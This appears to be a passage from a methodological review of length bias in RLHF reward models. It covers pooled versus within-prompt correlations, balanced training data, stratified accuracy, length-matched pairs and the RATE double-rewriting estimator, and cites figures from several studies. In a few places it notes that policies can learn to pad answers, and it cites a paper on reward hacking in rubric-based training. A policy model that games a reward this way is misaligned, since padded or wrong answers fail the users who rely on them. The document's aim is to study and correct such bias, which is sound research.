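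Developers still take reassurance from pooled correlations. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, reports a pooled correlation of 0.31 between length and reward over 5,000 prompts with five answers each, and concludes that length is not the dominant factor. But a pooled correlation of 0.31 is compatible with almost any correlation within prompts. A more useful result from the same check is that the reward model chose the longest of the five answers on 30.8 per cent of prompts, where a choice unrelated to length would give 20 per cent. Over 5,000 prompts, chance cannot plausibly explain that difference, so length was associated with the choice, though the longest answers may also have been better.

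Shen and colleagues also calculated correlations over whole evaluation sets, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. To reduce the length bias, they trained a small model alongside the main one to absorb the effect of length, then discarded it. The correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for a reward model built on the language model BLOOMZ and from 0.28 to 0.22 for one built on LLaMA. Because these figures are pooled across prompts, it is uncertain how much length bias remained within prompts.

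Within-prompt correlations for more recent reward models are much lower than those from 2023. The table gives Fein and colleagues' results before any correction, with 64 answers per prompt. OpenAssistant released DeBERTa in 2023, and the other four models were at or near the top of a public ranking when the researchers tested them.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval prompts | Grade-school mathematics |
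|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.297 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | +0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | +0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.024 |

These numbers suggest progress, but they do not measure how much. The prompts differ from those of 2023, and so do the language models that wrote the answers. If a language model writes answers of nearly equal length, length can hardly affect the reward, and the correlation will tend to be low even for a biased reward model. Lamparth and colleagues state formally that a reward's measured reliance on a feature depends on the reward, the chosen features and the test distribution. The developer should therefore report how widely the lengths varied and which model wrote the answers.

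Length can also have a large effect on reward when the Pearson correlation is close to zero, because reward may rise with length and then fall by a similar amount. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small model to predict reward from length alone. The predicted reward rose steeply with length among short answers, levelled off among longer ones, and in some cases dipped slightly for the longest. A plot of reward against length would show this kind of curve.

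A positive correlation with length may reflect extra content. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared answer length with rubric scores for 500 prompts, using answers from eight stages of a policy's training. Length correlated strongly with scores on criteria that require something to be present in the answer, but had essentially no relation to scores on criteria that require something to be absent. A longer answer has more chances to include a required item, which may be what the user needed. It also contains more claims that may be wrong, so a rubric made up mostly of things to include can reward the added content without penalizing its errors.

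Not every reward model favours length. When Singhal and colleagues trained one on harmlessness labels, the within-prompt correlation between length and reward was about −0.3. They thought this unsurprising, since a short refusal is often harmless. The result suggests that the labels strongly influence how length affects a model's scores, and they also tested that influence directly.

### Changing the training labels

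If a bias towards long answers in the labels causes the correlation, removing the bias should remove the correlation. Singhal and colleagues grouped their training pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of 10 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). If, for example, there were more pairs in which the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer than pairs in which it was 20 tokens shorter, they discarded the surplus. In the balanced data, the length rule does no better than guessing.

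They also tried adding comparisons that did not target length. For some prompts, they took the answer that had lost its original comparison and labelled it as preferred over a good answer to an unrelated prompt. To learn these labels, a reward model has to check whether an answer fits the prompt. Each cell in the table gives held-out accuracy, then the within-prompt correlation.

| Dataset | Standard data | Balanced data | With random pairings |
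|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5%, 0.72 | 52.6%, −0.13 | 62.5%, 0.35 |
| Stack | 70%, 0.55 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 72.6%, 0.37 |
| RLCD | 80%, 0.67 | 73.1%, 0.62 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the positive correlation and reduced accuracy to 52.6 per cent. With about 1,600 test pairs, the margin of error is roughly 2.4 points either way, so this is barely distinguishable from guessing, and it is lower than the 55.7 per cent that the length rule achieves. On Stack, the correlation also disappeared, but the model still ranked 61.9 per cent of pairs correctly, which shows that it had learned from something other than length. On RLCD, the balanced model's scores still correlated with length almost as strongly as before.

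The lost accuracy is hard to interpret because the researchers balanced the training data but tested every model on the original test sets, where longer answers still win more often. A model that stops using length will lose some accuracy there even if it judges content just as well. Balancing also shrinks the training data, by at least 11 per cent of the WebGPT pairs and 26 per cent of the RLCD pairs, based on the length rule's figures and ignoring ties. The random pairings avoid both problems, and they roughly halved the WebGPT correlation while accuracy rose by a point. High accuracy on these datasets therefore doesn't require a correlation as strong as the standard models had.

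To find out why balancing had failed on RLCD, the team studied how reward models learn individual pairs. They trained each model for five passes through its data and, after every pass but the first, recorded its confidence in each training pair, defined as the preferred answer's reward minus the other answer's. A large positive value marks an "easy" pair, ranked correctly by a wide margin, and a large negative value marks a confident mistake. Most pairs stayed close to zero throughout, so the models learned little from most of the data.

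The researchers then grouped the pairs by average confidence and found that the length rule's accuracy rose steadily with confidence. In most easy pairs, the preferred answer was the longer one. In the overwhelming majority of confident mistakes, the model scored the longer answer higher although the shorter one was labeled as preferred. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small number of easy, length-biased pairs dominates training. This could explain the RLCD result, because balancing equalizes the number of pairs in each direction but not how easily a model learns from them.

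The evidence for that explanation is mixed. A reward model that favours length for any reason will be most confident where length agrees with the label, so this pattern alone does not show that easy pairs caused the bias. The team also retrained on only the low-confidence pairs, roughly half of each dataset. The correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD and from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, and accuracy dropped on all three. If easy pairs were the main cause, removing them should have had a larger effect. Increasing the model from 7 to 13 billion parameters improved accuracy only slightly, so model size was not the main limit either.

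### Accuracy when the preferred answer is shorter

A single accuracy figure combines pairs where the preferred answer is longer with pairs where it is shorter. Reporting accuracy separately for each group is called stratified accuracy. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs, and the preferred answer is longer in 600 of them.

| | Preferred answer longer (600 pairs) | Preferred answer shorter (400 pairs) | All pairs |
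|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 100% (600) | 0% (0) | 60% |
| Model A | 90% (540) | 40% (160) | 70% |
| Model B | 70% (420) | 70% (280) | 70% |

Held-out accuracy cannot distinguish the two models. But on pairs where the shorter answer is labelled better, model A is right only 40 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. It ranks the longer answer first in 780 of the 1,000 pairs, although the longer answer is labelled better in only 600. Model B is equally accurate whether the longer or the shorter answer is labelled better.

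The difference also affects accuracy on other test sets. If a new set had 400 pairs with a longer preferred answer and 600 with a shorter one, and accuracy within each group stayed the same, model A would score 60 per cent and model B would still score 70. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports a similar drop, with informativeness in place of length. The judges, models that assess answers about images, tended to favour the more informative answer even when it was wrong. They scored above 65 per cent when informativeness was misleading in 32 per cent of the pairs, but only just above chance when the researchers raised that share to half.

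The same paper defines length bias as accuracy where the preferred answer is longer minus accuracy where it is shorter. Model A's bias is +50 points and model B's is zero. A negative value would indicate a preference for shorter answers. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced a similar measure, based on a fairness criterion called equal opportunity. Under this criterion, a language model judge is unbiased if it agrees with people equally often whether they chose the longer or the shorter answer. On Anthropic's preference data, the departure from equality was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. Both models often chose the longer answer when people had found the shorter one more helpful.

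Singhal and colleagues did not report stratified accuracy, but their figures set some limits on it. If the longer answer is preferred in 55.7 per cent of WebGPT test pairs, an overall accuracy of 61.5 per cent could come from 80 per cent accuracy on those pairs and 38 per cent on the rest, or from 61.5 per cent on both. At the extreme, the model could be right on every pair where the longer answer is preferred and on only 13 per cent of the rest. On RLCD, where overall accuracy was 80 per cent, the corresponding minimum is about 46 per cent. The RLCD minimum is a tighter limit, but neither minimum shows that a model can recognize a good short answer.

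Stratified accuracy helps to interpret a drop in overall accuracy after a length correction. In Zhao and colleagues' test set, the preferred answer was the longer one in 58 per cent of pairs. Their correction lowered accuracy on those pairs, raised it on the others and slightly reduced the total. They argue that the model had not become worse at judging answers, because a length-biased model can inflate its overall score by doing well on the majority. The argument is sound for these results, but it would fail if accuracy had dropped in both groups, and the overall figure alone could not have revealed that.

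A gap between the groups does not prove length bias, because the pairs differ in other ways. Annotators may have chosen the shorter answer mainly when the two were almost equally good, which would make the labels in that group noisier and harder for any model to match. A second set of annotators could label a sample from both groups to check whether human agreement also drops. A gap can even result from the best strategy for predicting labels. If a model cannot tell which answer is better and longer answers usually win, picking the longer one will be right more often than guessing at random. Accuracy gained this way would support the claim that the model predicts labels, but not that it measures helpfulness.

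Dividing the pairs into only two groups is also crude, because an answer that is three words longer counts the same as one that is three hundred words longer. In another experiment, Saito and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to three creative-writing prompts, with 100 answers per prompt. GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer when the difference in length was large, and how its preference changed with the difference varied between prompts. A fuller report would therefore group the pairs by the size of the difference as well as its direction. Even with two groups, some datasets have too few pairs in one of them for a reliable estimate. In *JudgmentBench*, the better answer was shorter in only 0.7 per cent of comparisons.

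### Length-matched pairs

Pairs of nearly equal length are worth evaluating as a separate group, because length can barely help a reward model rank them. A tester can collect such pairs by filtering an existing preference dataset, or by sampling many answers to each prompt and looking for two that have the same length but differ in quality. Sampling yields more pairs, but someone then has to judge the quality of each answer, unless the task has a checkable result.

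The tester has to choose a unit of length. Reward models take tokens as input, so matching by tokens controls most directly for what the model could detect. Users read words, however, and two answers with the same word count can differ considerably in tokens if one contains code, web addresses or rare names. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, which varies between models. *PIKA* counted characters, which avoids that problem but makes an answer with long technical terms look longer than it would by word count. A tester can reasonably match on one unit and check that the average difference in the others is small.

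The tolerance, meaning the largest difference that still counts as a match, works better as a percentage than as a fixed number, because ten tokens are 4 per cent of an average answer in Stack but 22 per cent of one in RLCD. Broad bands are worse, since in the 200-word bands that Hu and colleagues used, a 20-word answer can count as equal in length to a 190-word one. *JudgmentBench* used stricter limits in a follow-up experiment on length. The researchers asked a language model for answers within 2 per cent of a target word count and accepted the first complete answer within 5 per cent that also met their other conditions.

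Even when pairs are matched to a strict tolerance, length can still predict the preferred answer. If the preferred answer is 3 per cent longer in every matched pair, a model that only counts words will score 100 per cent. The tester should therefore apply the length rule again to the matched pairs and continue only if it scores close to 50 per cent. If the preferred answer is longer in too many pairs, or shorter in too many, discarding some of those pairs will restore the balance.

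Matching by length discards many pairs. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 pairs fall within a 5 per cent tolerance and the reward model ranks 65 per cent of them correctly. The margin of error is about 10 points, so the model's true accuracy could be 55 or 75 per cent. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 970 matched pairs, which at the same match rate would require starting with about 12,000. A looser tolerance would keep more pairs but allow larger length differences to affect the result. The tester should report the tolerance and the number of pairs and prompts remaining after matching.

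Fein and colleagues recently ran a mathematics test that was close to length-matched. The original correct and incorrect solutions had similar average lengths, though the researchers did not match each pair. The four newer reward models preferred the correct solution 75.2 to 84.9 per cent of the time. DeBERTa did so 49.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, but reached 83.7 per cent after a language model lengthened the correct solutions. The newer models scored only 56.2 to 71.0 per cent with the lengthened solutions, so a test set in which every correct solution was long would have ranked DeBERTa first. The result covers only mathematics, and DeBERTa might still recognize better advice at equal length.

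Good accuracy on length-matched pairs shows that a model uses something besides length, but that may be another shortcut. Two 150-word answers can differ in how much information they contain, whether they use headings and lists, and how confident they sound. If annotators like bullet points, a reward model can choose the preferred answer by detecting them. The difference in information is harder to classify. Hu and colleagues treat it as part of what people value, and at equal length the answer with more relevant information usually is more helpful. Matching the answers on information as well would remove some of the helpfulness that the model is supposed to detect.

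Matching also selects an unusual set of answers. In data where better answers are generally longer, a matched pair is likely to contain a good answer that is shorter than most good answers or a bad one that is longer than most bad ones. The reward model may perform differently on such pairs than on ordinary ones. Some kinds of prompt also produce more matches than others. Requests for a two-sentence summary produce many because the user has fixed the length, while open requests for advice produce few.

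The most serious loss is that a strict tolerance can exclude pairs in which the extra length contains something the user needs, such as a comparison between tyre instructions with and without a necessary step. A reward model that had learned to penalize all additional words would do well on the remaining pairs and still score the incomplete instructions higher. Loosening the tolerance restores such pairs but lets length vary again, and in ordinary data the longer answer will usually differ from the shorter one in several other ways too.

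## Rewritten pairs that change length alone or content alone

Length-matched pairs come from existing answers, so the tester has little control over how the two answers differ. The tester can instead take one answer, rewrite it to change a single attribute, and score both versions with the reward model. This makes a counterfactual pair, in which one version shows what the other would have looked like if only that attribute had been different. Fein and colleagues made such pairs by having a language model lengthen correct mathematics solutions. Unlike mathematics solutions, most answers have no checkable result, so the tester needs another way to find out whether the rewriting changed anything besides length.

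### The effect of length on reward

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, treat an attribute such as length the way a medical trial treats a drug. Each answer has a label *W*, which is 1 if the answer is long and 0 if it is short. For a prompt *X*, *Y*(1) is the long version of an answer and *Y*(0) is the short version of the same answer, with the same topic, tone and facts. The average treatment effect is the average difference in reward between the two versions:

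$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\right]$$

Nobody can calculate this from ordinary data, because each answer exists in only one version. The easy substitute, which Reber and colleagues call the naive method, is to subtract the average reward of the short answers from that of the long ones:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(X,Y)\mid W=1\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[R(X,Y)\mid W=0\right]$$

The difference in average reward between long and short answers can be very different from the treatment effect of length. Suppose a reward model gives every correct answer 5 and every wrong answer 2, whatever its length. In the test data, 80 per cent of the long answers and 40 per cent of the short ones are correct. The long answers then average 4.4 and the short ones 3.2, a difference of 1.2, but the treatment effect is zero because changing only an answer's length would leave its reward unchanged.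 Comparing only answers to the same prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the longer of two answers may also be the correct one.

The effect of length on reward can also depend on how long the original answer was. Averaging over long answers gives the effect on the treated, which is how much reward they would lose if shortened. Averaging over short answers gives the effect on the untreated, which is how much reward they would gain if lengthened. The second figure is more relevant to a developer who worries that a policy will learn to pad its answers.

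An instruction to make an answer longer is also ambiguous, because a rewriter can repeat the answer, add pleasantries or explain a step more fully. A good helpfulness model should respond differently to each. Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable, and note that the wording of the rewriting instruction determines which attribute the test measures. The instruction for testing a helpfulness model should therefore say what kind of text to add.

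### The two arms of the test

A complete test has two arms. The first changes an answer's length but keeps its content, and the second changes the content but keeps the length. The table uses the short leap-year answer, "366; the extra day is 29 February."

| | Length changes, content stays | Content changes, length stays |
|---|---|---|
| Example of an edit | Restate the question and repeat the total | "365; the extra day is 31 December." |
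| If the score measures helpfulness | The reward barely moves, or falls a little because the padding wastes time | The reward falls clearly |
| If the score measures length | The reward rises | The reward barely moves |

Either test alone is easy to pass. A model that gave every answer the same reward would pass the test that changes only length, and a model that lowered the reward for errors but raised it for every extra word would pass the test that changes only content. The length test also needs prompts that don't specify a length.

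The size of the change in reward matters as well as its direction. A developer can compare the two kinds of rewrite by calculating how many words of padding would offset a factual error. If fifty words of padding raise the reward by 0.2 and a wrong date lowers it by 2, padding is a minor influence. If the padding raises it by 2 and the wrong date lowers it by 0.2, a padded wrong answer will score higher than a short correct one.

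### Why one rewrite is not enough

Writing thousands of pairs by hand is expensive, so researchers have a language model do it. Reber and colleagues gave GPT-4o the instruction "Adjust this answer so it's longer, but change *nothing* else", with "shorter" in place of "longer" for answers that were already long. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60.

GPT-4o did change other things. It corrected spelling, removed stray formatting tags from film reviews, and gave informal forum answers a tidier layout and a slightly formal tone. Suppose a short, untidy answer scores 2.0, and the reward model adds 0.1 for extra length and 0.5 for tidiness. The longer rewrite then scores 2.6, and comparing it with the original would credit the whole 0.6 gain to length, although most of it came from tidying.

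To fix this, Reber and colleagues propose rewriting the rewrite. GPT-4o shortens the longer version, and the result is short like the original but tidy like the first rewrite, so it scores 2.5. The two rewrites' scores differ by 0.1, which is the correct effect of length. The original answer provides the content for the rewrites, but its score is not used in the comparison.

In their clearest real example, the attribute is whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should have no effect. The researchers added typing errors to 30 per cent of the words in reviews that began with a vowel and left the other reviews unchanged. They then asked GPT-4o to change how each review began, and to change it back. This model's rewards are negative, and higher is better.

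| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect of a vowel from one rewrite | Effect of a vowel from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a vowel, has typing errors | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Begins with a consonant, has no added errors | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The first review opened "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o removed the opening "It", as instructed, but also corrected the spelling. The reward rose by 2.0, so under the one-rewrite method, beginning with a vowel appears to lower a review's reward by 2.0 points. In the second rewrite, GPT-4o restored the "It" and left the spelling correct. The reward stayed at −5.6, so the false effect disappeared. The naive method, which subtracts one original's reward from the other's, would have given −2.4.

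GPT-4o made a different kind of error with the second review. It changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" in the first rewrite and to "My ex-girlfriend" in the second. Both rewrites contain the change in meaning, so it could not produce a difference between them.

### The estimator and its assumptions

Write Re(*y*, *w*) for a rewrite of answer *y* that gives it label *w*. The estimate for a single answer depends on whether the original was short (*W* = 0) or long (*W* = 1):

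$$\hat{\tau} = \begin{cases} R(x,\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } W=0 \\ R(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(x,\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } W=1 \end{cases}$$

In both cases the calculation subtracts the reward of a short rewrite from the reward of a long one. The average over all answers estimates the average treatment effect, and the averages over the originally long and originally short answers estimate the two directional effects. Reber and colleagues call the method RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators).

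Their proof divides an answer into the target attribute *W*, the features *Z* that rewriting leaves alone, such as topic and language, and the features ξ that it may alter, such as spelling. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that the reward is a sum, with one part that depends on *W* and *Z* and another that depends on ξ:

$$R = R_{W,Z}(X,W,Z) + R_{\xi}(X,\xi)$$

The second is that every rewrite draws its new ξ from the same distribution, regardless of the original answer or which way the rewriter changes *W*. The ξ part then has the same expected value in both rewrites, so subtracting one reward from the other leaves, on average, only the effect of *W*. With a single rewrite, the comparison is with the original answer, which still has its own ξ, so the ξ parts don't cancel. Given independent samples and bounded rewards, the estimate is correct on average and its error shrinks with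 the square root of the number of answers, though the estimate for any one answer can still be wrong.

Each assumption can fail for length. Additivity fails if, for example, headings improve a long answer but look absurd on a short one. More seriously, lengthening and shortening may have different side effects. A model tends to add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one. In the invented example above, suppose the longer rewrite also gained a fact worth 0.4, which the second rewrite then dropped. The three rewards would be 2.0, 3.0 and 2.5, and the estimated effect of length would be 0.5, of which 0.4 would be due to the fact. Double rewriting removes side effects that both rewrites share, but not one that always accompanies the longer version.

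Losing content in the first rewrite causes the opposite error. To test the effect of helpfulness, Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite a list of five hit songs to be less helpful, and it returned "Here are some songs from the 2000s." Asked to make that more helpful, it added a friendly opening but no songs. The original list received a reward of 0.102, the first rewrite 0.059 and the second 0.068. The original therefore beat the first rewrite by 0.043, while the second beat it by only 0.009. The smaller difference greatly understates the songs' effect on the reward, because neither rewrite contained any. The content arm is therefore more prone to this problem than the length arm, and a tester who wants to restore deleted facts has to give the rewriter access to them.

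### Tests with known answers

Reber and colleagues tested the estimator where they knew roughly what the result should be. In the typing-error experiment, they varied the share of misspelled words. The naive and one-rewrite estimates became more negative as the errors increased, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

To test the effect of length, the researchers replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which scores how positive a text is. A film review's length should hardly affect that score. They drew about 9,000 reviews in different proportions, raising the share of positive reviews that were long from 50 to 100 per cent and lowering the share of negative reviews that were long from 50 per cent to zero. The naive estimate changed sharply as these proportions changed. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero throughout, though the one-rewrite estimate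 drifted downwards as the correlation between length and positive sentiment grew.

The correct answer in both tests was about zero, so an estimator that always returned zero would have passed. A third experiment partly addresses this problem. The researchers measured how helpfulness affected the scores a reward model called ArmoRM gave to HelpSteer answers, where the true effect should be positive, while making helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex. As this correlation increased, the naive estimate grew, but the rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, as correct estimates would. Nobody knew the true size of the effect, however, so the experiment could not show that the estimates were the right size.

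Naive estimates of the effect of length were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates for reward models that were then among the best on RewardBench. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. They also compared a reward model named FsfairX with one that the company NCSOFT had designed to correct several of FsfairX's suspected biases, including length. The newer model improved on length less than the naive comparison suggested, and it may have begun to penalize complex answers.

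The choice of method can change whether extra length appears to raise or lower an answer's reward. One forum answer explained in about 70 words why shaking one's limbs after a stretch feels good, and ArmoRM gave it a reward of 0.113. GPT-4o expanded it to about 115 words, which raised the reward to 0.127, then cut the expanded version to about 55 words, which raised it to 0.138. Using one rewrite, which compares the expanded version with the original, the estimated effect of extra length is an increase of 0.013. Using two rewrites, which compares the expanded version with the shortened one, the estimate is a decrease of 0.011.

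The paper lists rewards for eight more forum answers, chosen at random. With one rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight, by an average of 0.019. With two rewrites, it scores higher in five of the eight, and the average difference falls to 0.002. The largest corrections are in answers that were originally short and untidy, as the explanation about side effects predicts. Eight answers are far too few to measure ArmoRM's length bias, but they illustrate how most of an apparent preference for length can disappear when both versions come from the same rewriter.

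### Comparing reward models with people

A treatment effect shows what a reward model does, but we need a standard to judge whether that is a fault. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the RATE procedure to make pairs and then asked people which version they preferred. It studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

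Each feature had 100 queries. Those for length, structure and jargon were single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to be longer, and then shortened the rewrite. The researchers compared the two rewrites and discarded the original. Three people judged every pair, and the majority's choice was final. Paid participants judged four features, but three of the researchers judged vagueness because its questions were technical.

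The study tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork collection of preference data, and three language models as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). For each feature, the researchers calculated how often a model favoured the version with more of it (skew) and how often the model's choice conflicted with the human majority (miscalibration).

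On average, the reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1 per cent of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7 per cent, so the models and people must have disagreed on at least 26 per cent of the length pairs. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of pairs. They disagreed more than 50 per cent of the time for jargon and for vagueness, and least often for list structure, which the models favoured in 89.5 per cent of pairs and people favoured nearly as often. The language-model judges also disagreed with people, most of all on length and vagueness.

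The researchers then correlated the amount of each feature with the choices. The average correlation over the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model, so people slightly disfavored versions with more of a feature and the model moderately favored them. These averages do not show the correlation for length alone.

The human labels for length are very noisy. After the researchers removed ties and three-way splits, 89 pairs remained, and the majority preferred the longer version in 30 of them (33.7 per cent). The agreement score, which counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, was 71.9 per cent for length, the lowest of the five features. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75 per cent, though votes for a tie could lower that slightly. The majority choice on a particular pair is therefore weak evidence about which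 version was better. The overall preference for shorter versions is more secure, because chance would rarely produce a split as uneven as 30 to 59.

It is also unclear what the people were objecting to. The paper's example of a length rewrite starts with a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise. The 41-word rewrite adds details, such as jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and lower cortisol, and replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification through resistance training". A reward model might score this version higher for its information, while a person might reject it for its jargon. If many pairs resembled this one, the 60.1 per cent measures a response to length and detail together, not to length alone.

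### Retraining on rewritten pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used rewriting to correct the reward models. They took pairs from the training data and had GPT-4o exaggerate a feature in the rejected answer. They then trained the models to prefer the original chosen answer to this altered version. For length, they used 1,000 such examples.

Averaged over the five features, conflict with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the gap between how often the models and people preferred the altered version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The table gives the change in percentage points for each feature, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

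| Feature | Change in how often models favour it | Change in conflict with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

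The retrained models agreed with people more often on jargon and vagueness. On length, they chose the longer version less often, but the change in agreement is compatible with no improvement or with a moderate decline. Noisy labels may be obscuring a real gain. Or the models may have learned to favour length less without learning to recognize padding, because the altered answer was always the one to reject and no example showed a necessary addition in the preferred answer.

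Conflict rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, although both intervals include zero. The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, because the original models had favoured lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers less often than people did.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Reber and colleagues found that much apparent length bias came from naive evaluation. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double rewriting and found a substantial preference for longer versions. These findings can both be true, although they look contradictory.

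The studies summarize their pairs differently. RATE averages the changes in reward, while skew is the percentage of changes that are positive. In ten pairs, a reward model might raise the score of six longer versions by 0.10 and lower the other four by 0.15. It would then favour length in 60 per cent of pairs but have an average effect of zero. Similarly, on the eight random forum answers, ArmoRM scored the longer rewrite higher in 62.5 per cent of cases, with an average effect close to zero. If the differences in reward followed a bell curve, a skew of 60.1 per cent would correspond to a small average effect, about a quarter of their standard deviation.

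The two studies also use different standards. Reber and colleagues compare their estimate with zero and with the larger naive estimate, while Bharadwaj and colleagues compare theirs with human judgments, which favoured the shorter version about twice as often as the longer one. A reward model with no length effect would favour the longer version about half the time, more often than people did, so it would count as biased toward length by the second standard.

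The models and texts differ too. Reber and colleagues measured length effects on human-written forum answers and film reviews, which left GPT-4o a lot to clean up. Bharadwaj and colleagues started from GPT-4o's own answers and tested reward models trained on other data. The rewriting instructions were almost identical, so differences in their wording are unlikely to explain the results.

These reward models most likely had some preference for longer rewrites, weaker than the naive method suggests but stronger than the people in the study wanted. Neither study shows how much of that preference was for length itself and how much was for information that GPT-4o added. Scoring both sets of pairs with both groups of reward models, and reporting the average change and the share of positive changes, would show whether any disagreement remains.

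### Building both arms at scale

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) made pairs that change only length and pairs that change only content. They started with 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and used GPT-4o-mini to produce about 945,000 rewritten comparisons.

To change only the length, the model added or removed filler, redundant phrases and repeated sentences, or paraphrased or reformatted the answer. To change only the content, it removed or elaborated on details, replaced facts with others of the same type, or turned figurative language into literal statements. For an answer about a musician, for example, it added the filler "it is indeed true that" in one rewrite and changed "fourth studio album" to "fifth" in another. The researchers treated two answers as equally long if they fell into the same one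 of five bands, such as 98 to 204 tokens. One answer in that band can be twice as long as another, so the content-only rewriting does not control length very tightly.

The researchers measured length bias by checking whether a reward model's ranking of two answers flipped after they rewrote one to a different length, supposedly without changing its meaning. For example, a model might score a long answer A 3.0 and a shorter answer B 2.5, but score A only 2.2 once it is rewritten to B's length. The researchers flagged a pair as length-biased when more than half of its rewritten comparisons flipped, which happened in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.43 per cent).

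This figure probably overstates the effect of length. Each comparison sets a rewritten answer against an original one, so GPT-4o-mini's unintended changes don't cancel out; with double rewriting, they would. Some rankings would also flip after a paraphrase of the same length, particularly when the original scores were close. Without the flip rate for such paraphrases, we can't tell how many of the 23,651 reversals were due to length. The figure also depends on the starting sample, which contained only pairs whose preferred answer was longer.

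Kim and colleagues retrained reward models on the flipped pairs and on matching pairs from the content arm, then tested the models on Chatbot Arena comparisons in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The baseline reward model agreed with people 24.9 per cent of the time, and two fully retrained models agreed 49.3 and 50.8 per cent of the time. Retraining removed a strong tendency to choose the longer answer, but guessing would score about the same as the retrained models. On the first version of RewardBench, the baseline model averaged 48.6 per cent and the same two retrained models averaged 50.6 and 48.6 per cent respectively, so the retrained models showed little ability to recognize better answers on either test.

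Policies trained on the corrected rewards nevertheless did much better on AlpacaEval, where an automatic judge compared their answers with Llama 2's. Their length-controlled win rates were about 36 and 37 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for a policy trained on the baseline reward, and their answers were roughly half as long. This is evidence that the corrected rewards improved the policies by that judge's standard, but because the accuracies were near chance, it is unclear which part of the reward produced the gain.

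The labels in the content arm are questionable. Kim and colleagues trained the reward model to prefer each original answer to its content-altered version, assuming that the alteration made it worse. Replacing a correct fact with a wrong one does make an answer worse, but elaboration may improve it. In one of their examples, "Studying improves cognitive skills" becomes "Reading books enhances memory and focus", a different and arguably more specific claim. A reward model could score the new sentence higher and still be sensitive to content.

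### Checking the rewrites

Kim and colleagues used a trained classifier to check whether their rewrites had preserved or changed the meaning, but its training labels came from the rewriting method. Every pair from the length arm was labelled as having the same meaning, and every pair from the content arm as having different meanings. The classifier then filtered those same pairs and kept about 99 per cent of them. It could have told the two arms apart by recognizing typical filler phrases, and it had no independent examples from which to learn when a rewrite meant to preserve meaning had dropped a fact.

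A better check uses people who don't know how the pair was made. They list the claims in each version, and the tester counts the claims that appear in only one. Length pairs should have almost no such claims, and content pairs should have the intended ones. The people should also say which version of a content pair is more helpful, so that the tester doesn't have to assume the rewriter made the answer worse. Reber and colleagues checked their rewrites by reading them, and they concede that judging rewrite quality is ultimately subjective. They did find some failures this way. GPT-4o sometimes answered a question it was supposed to rewrite. When told to make a neutral question about folding clothes more positive and then more negative, it described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size".

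The rewriting instructions also need checking. Bharadwaj and colleagues print the same prompt for removing list structure as for removing flattery. This may be only a printing error, but if GPT-4o received the flattery prompt in both cases, the structure pairs did not isolate structure.

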